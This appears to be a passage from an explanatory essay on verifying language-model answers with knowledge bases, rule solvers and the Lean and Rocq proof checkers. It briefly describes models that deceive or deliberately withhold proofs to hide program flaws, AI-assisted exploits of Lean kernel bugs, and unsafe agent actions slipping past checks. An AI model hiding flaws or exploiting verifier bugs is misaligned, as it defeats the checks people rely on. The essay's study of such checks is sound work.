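3. It turns each derived fact into questions using templates. A question that agrees with the fact has the expected answer "yes", and one with the opposite meaning has the expected answer "no".
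4. It asks the model for a yes, a no or "I don't know", together with the facts behind its answer.
5. It compares the model's stated reasoning with the stored facts.

One of the paper's examples uses a transitive rule, which lets the program chain two facts of the same type:

located_in(Haruki Murakami, Kyoto)

located_in(Kyoto, Japan)

located_in(X, Z) if located_in(X, Y) and located_in(Y, Z)

Setting X to Haruki Murakami, Y to Kyoto and Z to Japan gives located_in(Haruki Murakami, Japan). The program can then generate the question "Is it true that Haruki Murakami is located in Japan?" with "yes" as the expected answer. The rule is safe for towns and countries, but people move. Murakami was born in Kyoto and has also lived in the United States. If the stored location is out of date, the expected answer can be wrong even when the program's logic is correct.

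The comparison in the fifth step uses the relations and the names that appear in the model's reasoning. For a set A from the response and a set B from the store, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both. The tool reports a hallucination if either similarity is below 0.8. Suppose the store supplies two relations, and a model lists both of them along with a third that is also true. The similarity is 2/3, so the published formula flags the response even if everything in it is correct.

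Li and colleagues checked the threshold on 270 responses, and the tool classified all of them correctly. They estimate its accuracy at 271/272, or 99.6 percent, using Laplace's rule of adding one success and one failure to the record. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound of 98.6 percent. Neither figure is fully independent evidence, because the researchers used the same 270 responses to choose the threshold.

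On 7,200 questions in nine subject areas, the tool reported false answers or faulty reasoning in 24.7 to 59.8 percent of responses from six models. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT had a rate of 42.1 percent. The tool counts "I don't know" as correct. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of models to nine and added questions about time. GPT-4o's rate on the original questions was 28.1 percent, slightly worse than GPT-4's. On 1,800 questions about time, rates ranged from 16.7 to 39.2 percent.

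One such question is whether the television series *Ben 10*, which the store lists as running from 2005 to 2008, aired at some point in the first to third year after 2000. The program finds every starting year for which the answer is "yes" by subtracting three from the first year of the series and one from the last. This gives 2002 to 2007, which does not include 2000, so the expected answer is "no". Claude 3.5 gave the correct dates for the series but answered "yes".

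Li and colleagues prove that their translation of such questions into Prolog is sound and complete. The theorem takes the stored history as given, so it guarantees that the program reasons correctly from the recorded dates, but not that the dates are correct.

Questions generated with a language model instead of templates can contain further errors. In *GraphCert*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a small model write questions and answers from knowledge graphs and mark the evidence for each answer. Their checks rejected more than a third of the items in both healthcare and literature. In healthcare, 21.2 percent had a serious fault, such as a relation read in the wrong direction or an answer that did not match its evidence. Jiang and colleagues call the accepted items "certified", meaning that the items agree with the graph.

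### When a missing fact counts as false

Suppose a woman was born in 1846, but the knowledge base has no birth year for her. When a program asks Prolog whether she was born in 1846, Prolog finds nothing to support the claim and answers "no". This is the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever a knowledge base does not contain or imply counts as false. If K is the knowledge base, φ is a claim and K ⊢ φ means that φ follows from K, the resulting oracle is

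D(φ) = 1 if K ⊢ φ, and 0 otherwise

This oracle rejects every birth year for the woman, including the true one, 1846. With yes-or-no questions, the gap can even make the oracle accept a falsehood. The expected answer to "Was she born in 1846?" becomes "no", so a model that correctly answers "yes" fails.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown:

D(φ) = 1 if K ⊢ φ, 0 if K ⊢ ¬φ, and undefined otherwise

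When the records have a gap, this oracle gives no verdict instead of a false one. To reject a claim, it must be able to derive that the claim is false. For birth years, the rule that nobody has more than one is enough. If the store lists 1846, the oracle can reject 1847.

A rule like that does not work for relations with several correct answers. A store might list only Columbia University and Harvard Law School as places where Barack Obama studied, but he also studied at Occidental College. Someone has to establish that the list is complete. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two people checked whether each entry taken from Wikidata was true, whether the list of answers was complete, and whether the names referred to the right people or things. A third could break ties.

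Despite these problems, the closed-world assumption is common because it supplies an unlimited number of "no" questions. The 2025 version of Drowzee derives the negation of a relation whenever the stored fact is absent. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) writes a "no" question by choosing an answer that Wikidata lists for some other subject but not for the subject being asked about. It uses the full Wikidata graph, which reduces the number of missing facts but cannot eliminate them.

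Zheng and colleagues also report that human evaluators found their system 95.7 percent accurate. The evaluators judged whether each of 300 questions was clear and, for questions that needed more than a yes or no, whether the system had correctly compared the model's response with the stored answer. They did not check whether the stored answer was true.

The closed-world assumption does more harm when the knowledge base is missing more facts. In *Knowledge Vault* (2014), Dong and colleagues reported that 71 percent of the people in Freebase, a large knowledge base that Google then owned, had no recorded place of birth. If a region contained a birthplace question for each person in Freebase, a closed-world oracle would reject at least 71 percent of the answers from a model that was always right. An open-world oracle would give no verdict on answers about the people with no recorded birthplace.

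### How one wrong fact spreads

Inference rules multiply errors as well as facts. Suppose a knowledge base gives the woman's birth year as 1847 instead of 1846, and a program compares recorded years to work out which people were born in earlier years than others. If the knowledge base also contains 100 people born in 1846 and 100 born in 1847, the program gets her relation to all 200 wrong. It concludes that the first group was born a year before her, when they were born in the same year, and that the second group was born in the same year as her, when they were born a year later. The oracle therefore rejects a true statement and accepts a false one about each of these 200 pairs.

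Errors about places can spread even further. If a store puts a town in the wrong province and lists 500 people as born in that town, a transitive rule gives all 500 the wrong province of birth. An auditor who checks facts at random could easily miss the one mistake that caused these errors.

Longer chains of inference are also less reliable. If each fact is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all k facts in a chain are correct is

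pᵏ

Suchanek, Kasneci and Weikum built YAGO, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet. In 2007 they reported that about 95 percent of its facts were correct. The evaluators judged YAGO against Wikipedia, so this figure does not account for errors in Wikipedia. If errors are independent, all the facts behind a conclusion are correct about 90 percent of the time when it depends on two facts, and about 77 percent of the time when it depends on five. A conclusion can still be true by luck when one of those facts is false.

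Zheng and colleagues describe Wikidata as noisy, so they clean the parts they use by keeping only subjects that have entries in many languages, appear often in text and have alternative names. This favours well-known subjects, in whose entries more people are likely to have noticed mistakes, but it doesn't check whether the facts are correct. For a region that includes everyone in an encyclopedia, the filter would remove mainly the obscure people whose records most need checking.

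### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with rules instead of a list of facts. A customer uploads a document, such as a policy on parental leave, and the service drafts variables and logical rules from it. The customer can edit and test these rules. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks the answer against the rules.

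Suppose the policy gives leave to full-time employees who have worked for the company for at least 12 months. The rule R is

eligible ⇔ (months ≥ 12 ∧ full_time)

An employee writes that they have worked full time for 14 months, and the chatbot replies that they are entitled to leave. The translation produces the premises P, "months = 14 and full_time", and the claim C, "eligible". The solver can then test the claim and its opposite:

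- If R, P and ¬C cannot all be true, the claim follows from the rules and the answer is valid.
- If R, P and C cannot all be true, the claim contradicts the rules and the answer is invalid.
- If both combinations are possible, the rules and premises do not settle the matter.

Here the answer is valid. If the employee had not mentioned working full time, the solver would have found both combinations possible because, unlike a closed-world oracle, it does not treat missing information as false. If the rules and premises contradict each other, neither combination is possible, and any claim would seem both valid and invalid. The service reports that case separately.

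Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99 percent. This is a best case, and it presumably describes how often the service correctly determines whether an answer agrees with the formal rules. The solver's logic is exact, so most mistakes probably come from translation. The service compares several translations, which catches many errors but helps less when the language models all mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

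An error in the rules affects every verdict that depends on them. Suppose a policy requires at least 12 months of employment, but the service drafts the rule as "months > 12" and nobody notices. An employee with exactly 12 months then doesn't qualify under the formal rule. The checker rejects the correct answer "yes" and declares the false answer "no" valid, because it has proved that "no" follows from the rules it received.

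The checker examines each answer as the chatbot gives it, so it proves nothing about the model over a region of prompts. But a company can program its chatbot to show only answers that the checker finds valid. Every answer that users see then follows from the rules, even for prompts that nobody anticipated, provided that the translations are correct. The chatbot may have to withhold many useful answers, because the checker gives no verdict on anything the policy does not cover.

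### Narrow domains with maintained records

Someone who wants to use stored answers can reply that most of these failures come from trying to cover the whole world. A company with 40 rules about leave can have an expert read all of them, and can correct them when the policy changes. This is a good reply, especially where the record itself settles what is true. A woman was born in 1846 whatever the encyclopedia contains, but an employee's entitlement under company policy depends on what the policy states. Matching the current policy is then the same as being right about it. (The law may give employees further rights, which would need rules of their own.)

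The closed-world assumption can also be correct in such a domain. If a complete and current railway timetable shows no train at 3:10, no train is scheduled for 3:10, because the railway draws up the timetable as a full list. The same inference doesn't work for a missing birth year, since nobody has drawn up a full list of birth years.

For facts that the record only describes, maintenance lowers the error rate but rarely brings it to zero. Suppose a company keeps a register of 10,000 facts about its suppliers. If 100 of them change every month and staff take three days to enter each change, about 10 facts are out of date at any moment. An oracle with this error rate, one fact in 1,000, is good enough for many purposes, including most statistical certificates. But a proof that a model agrees with the whole register would guarantee that the model gives about 10 false answers.

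Updating a record is easier than retraining a model. When Zheng and colleagues asked about the head of state in England, one model answered "Elizabeth II", although Wikidata already listed Charles III. The knowledge base can also be the outdated one, if a model that searches the web finds a change before anyone has entered it.

A narrow domain also needs a boundary that a program can recognise. An employee might ask whether they can take leave to care for a friend's child, but the policy mentions only "family members". The translator has to decide whether the child counts as family before anyone can check the answer, and the policy's writers may never have considered the question.

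## Checkable domains: proof checkers in use

In mathematics, a few axioms settle a vast number of questions, and a program called a proof checker can test whether an argument follows from them. The checker doesn't have to find the argument, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it can check a language model's work without anyone verifying the model.

### How a proof checker works

Much of the recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, which its chief architect describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results.

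Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation S, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel rewrites 2 + 2 as S(2 + 1), then as S(S(2 + 0)), then as S(S(2)), which is 4. The statement "0 + n = n for every n" needs a proof by induction, because the first rule only covers a zero on the right. The proof has two parts. The first is that the statement holds for 0, and the second is that if it holds for some k, it also holds for S(k). The first part, 0 + 0 = 0, is an instance of the first rule. For the second part, 0 + S(k) equals S(0 + k) by the second rule, and that equals S(k) because the statement holds for k. By checking these few lines, the kernel verifies the statement for infinitely many numbers.

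A proof checker comes close to a sound oracle for formal statements. If the axioms are true and the checker's kernel works as intended, every statement whose proof it accepts is true. It isn't a complete oracle, because it rejects faulty proofs of true statements. A rejection therefore does not show that a statement is false. To show that, someone has to give the kernel a valid proof of the statement's negation.

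In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms. A built-in command lists everything a theorem assumes, so a reader can check for anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, and it did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

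The other bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture holds that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account that Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that had no gaps and that Lean accepted. The developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them. The 28 July notes of Lean (2026) add that the exploit worked even through comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

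A proof checker can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts a piece of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but the whole text when it ran as compiled code. From that contradiction, anything could be proved in Lean, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiled code is correct, and this axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms.

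### Releasing an answer only with a proof

Exact verifiers cannot handle large language models, but one can put a gate behind the model instead. Suppose that for each prompt x the model f returns an answer y and a proof π. A translator τ turns the prompt and the answer into a formal statement τ(x, y). The wrapped system W follows one rule:

W(x) = y if the checker accepts π as a proof of τ(x, y), and "no proven answer" otherwise

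It follows immediately that

∀x ∈ X: if W(x) releases y, then τ(x, y) has a proof

This holds for every prompt in the region X, and the argument for it doesn't depend on f. The model could be highly capable, trained to deceive, or generating random text, and W would still release only proved statements. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same point about AI-written software: hallucinations don't matter, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

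The translator has to take the question from the prompt, because a model that could choose the statement freely could answer every question with a trivial proof, such as one that 1 + 1 = 2.

In the multiplication region, the translator is a short program that reads a and b from the prompt and c from the answer, and writes a × b = c. If the model answers 56,088 for 123 times 456, the checker confirms the statement by working out the product, and W releases the answer. If the model answers 56,188, no proof exists (assuming arithmetic is consistent), so W abstains. If the model is right on 95 percent of the 810,000 prompts, W releases 769,500 answers, all true, and abstains on the other 40,500. The same gate works for ten-digit numbers, where nobody could run every prompt.

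A calculator would do better here because it never abstains. The gate is useful when a proof is harder to find than to check. For example, if a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime, it can answer "no" and supply the factors 83 × 97. The checker then only has to multiply two numbers instead of searching for factors.

Requiring a checked proof for every answer reduces coverage, and because arithmetic is undecidable, no such system can cover all of it. The user also learns very little from an abstention. The model's answer may have been false, or true but too hard for it to prove. The model may also have deliberately withheld a proof, for example to hide a flaw in a program. The proof checker keeps false answers out but can't prevent this.

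More computing time can increase coverage by letting a model attempt each problem repeatedly. If a model finds a proof on 20 percent of its attempts at a problem, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed about 89 percent of the time. A sound checker never accepts a falsehood, however many attempts the model makes, but a fallible judge might accept one on any attempt. If a judge accepts one false answer in 1,000, a model that submits 1,000 new false answers has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Rare bugs in a proof checker's kernel matter for the same reason, because a system that submits millions of proofs is in effect searching for them.

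### Mathematics in 2026

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the largest release of AI-written mathematics so far. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Accepting only manuscripts with checked proofs would have excluded those three, but also nearly 400 others that OpenAI had not withdrawn by mid-November.

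Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may prove something other than the main result. According to Xena, 290 theorems in the release have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. Xena's post also says that nobody has yet done basic checks on many of the papers, such as comparing the formal statement with the one in the paper, though it gives no reason to expect failures.

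GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar division in six papers that OpenAI dated 4 December, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers claim that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would refute the conjecture, and a public build report records that Lean accepted the proof for one. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but the checked theorem does not cover that claim.

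Checked proofs can also be very long. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the language model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, largely autonomously. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and has no gaps.

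Someone has to run the checker before people can rely on the result, but nobody has to read the 13 million lines. The Xena blogger ran out of memory when trying this on their own computer, and declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Software in 2026

Programs are also formal objects, so a checker can verify claims about how they behave on a whole input region. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that the program does not crash on any input.

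According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, accepted them, and the work took a few weeks.

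The proofs apply to a model of a computer in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. They don't rule out crashes outside this model or other kinds of bug. Claude patched some bugs before completing the proofs. It could not prove some targets, which are the abstentions in this case, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets.

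Showing that a program never crashes also doesn't show that its output is right, since a program that ignored its input and stopped at once wouldn't crash either. De Moura describes a more ambitious case, in which an AI system converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The significance of that proof depends on how "correct" is defined. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a file restores the original, but a program that saves no space because it leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement.

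In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing the proof to choosing the specification and the model of the system. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but think it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

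### From a sentence to a formal statement

The gate guarantees the formal statement τ(x, y), but the user reads the ordinary sentence y. To conclude that the sentence is true, one needs a further premise for every answer that W releases:

if τ(x, y) has a proof, then T(x, y) = 1

People can inspect the translator for multiplication and see that this holds. A person or a language model usually translates mathematics written in ordinary prose, and the kernel cannot check that translation.

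Xena gives an example of how easily a translation goes wrong. The following looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ: n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, however, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, but would accept a one-line proof of its negation. A gated system that used this translation could answer "no" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and give a proof that the kernel would accept.

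Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. One common fault involves subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0. Another is a set of contradictory assumptions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number below 3 and above 5 is prime, and also a proof that none is, because there are no such numbers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 percent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a collection of school-level problems on which AI systems had competed for years.

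Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI translators make such mistakes. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and had an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translate them into Lean, with tools for searching and for testing its drafts. Two language models then judged whether each translation kept the meaning, and three people reviewed every translation that compiled but that the judges had not both accepted:

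| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Lean could not compile the translation | 29 |
| Both judges accepted it | 131 |
| The judges did not accept it, but most reviewers found it faithful | 13 |
| The judges did not accept it, and most reviewers agreed | 54 |

At least 27 percent of the 198 translations that compiled stated something other than the original theorem. Lean's error messages helped the agent write more translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear can end up with a valid statement of a different theorem.

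Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83 percent of the single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 percent of its own under the same conditions. The two newer models had 54 rejections between them, and a further review classified only four of these as translation errors. The reviewers were language models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, although Lean confirmed some of the judge's mistakes by proving that translations with different grades were equivalent. The review did not cover accepted translations. People rejected about 4 percent of those in the earlier audits, and the share is probably lower for models that make fewer mistakes. Textbook statements are a fairly easy case, because Lean's main library already defines most of the concepts.

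The definitions needed to state a research-level theorem may not have been formalized yet. The Xena post describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post calls the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since an error in a definition would often make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, as with Fermat. But the proof's existence gives less protection against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

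One remedy is for people to write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, presents 7,559 such statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review each one. Contributors also prove simple facts about new definitions to catch mistakes such as a forgotten zero. Even so, contributors have had to fix 291 wrong statements. The project regularly runs AI provers on the whole collection, and when one proves or disproves a statement, it is usually because the statement was wrong.

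Sometimes a proof still works after a mistake in the formal statement is corrected. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra assumption, but the AI system Aristotle found a proof that did not use it. In other cases the mistake is in the original text. Attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question needed several more conditions.

Major results have used statements from the collection. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, a formal proof of the existing statement confirmed it. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time also uses the collection's statement, with only technical changes. In both cases, the statement was already written, so the prover could not adjust it to fit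 the proof.

Formalising mathematics faster than people can review it is risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly will probably cause "lasting damage".

### Beyond mathematics and code

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion φ follows from premises Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ. The conclusion is true if everything in Γ is true. In ordinary mathematics, Γ contains a few axioms that people have examined for decades. For a claim about the world, Γ must also contain factual premises, which the checker accepts without checking whether they are true.

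Suppose Γ contains the encyclopedia entry for the woman born in 1846, which wrongly gives her birth year as 1847, and the rule that whatever the encyclopedia records is true. The checker then accepts a proof that she was born in 1847, and the gate releases a false answer even though every step of the proof is valid. Without the rule, only a weaker answer remains, "the encyclopedia gives 1847", which is true and safe to release. The user then has to decide how far to trust the encyclopedia.

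In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds on this distinction in a design for medicine, law and finance. Lean checks calculations and rules applied to a language model's output, such as whether the share of contradicted claims in an answer stays below a limit. Koomullil does not attempt to prove that a diagnosis is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world. Each certificate depends on named assumptions, for instance that another model has judged correctly whether a passage supports a claim. Lean cannot test these assumptions, but anyone can see them and reject them.

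In one of Koomullil's experiments, on questions that come with source passages, the checks caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of answers. They can't catch a falsehood that the sources repeat. In another experiment, Lean checked the actions an AI agent proposed on a set of files. It blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a simple list of forbidden commands. The remaining unsafe actions passed with valid proofs because the written conditions for a safe action did not cover them.

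The method therefore applies most readily where people have already agreed on formal rules, such as those for tax calculations and timetables, or the business rules that companies give to commercial checkers. A checker can confirm a tax calculation, but someone still has to verify the income stated on the form. When the question is whether a policy will reduce unemployment, a checker could prove only what a particular economic model implies.
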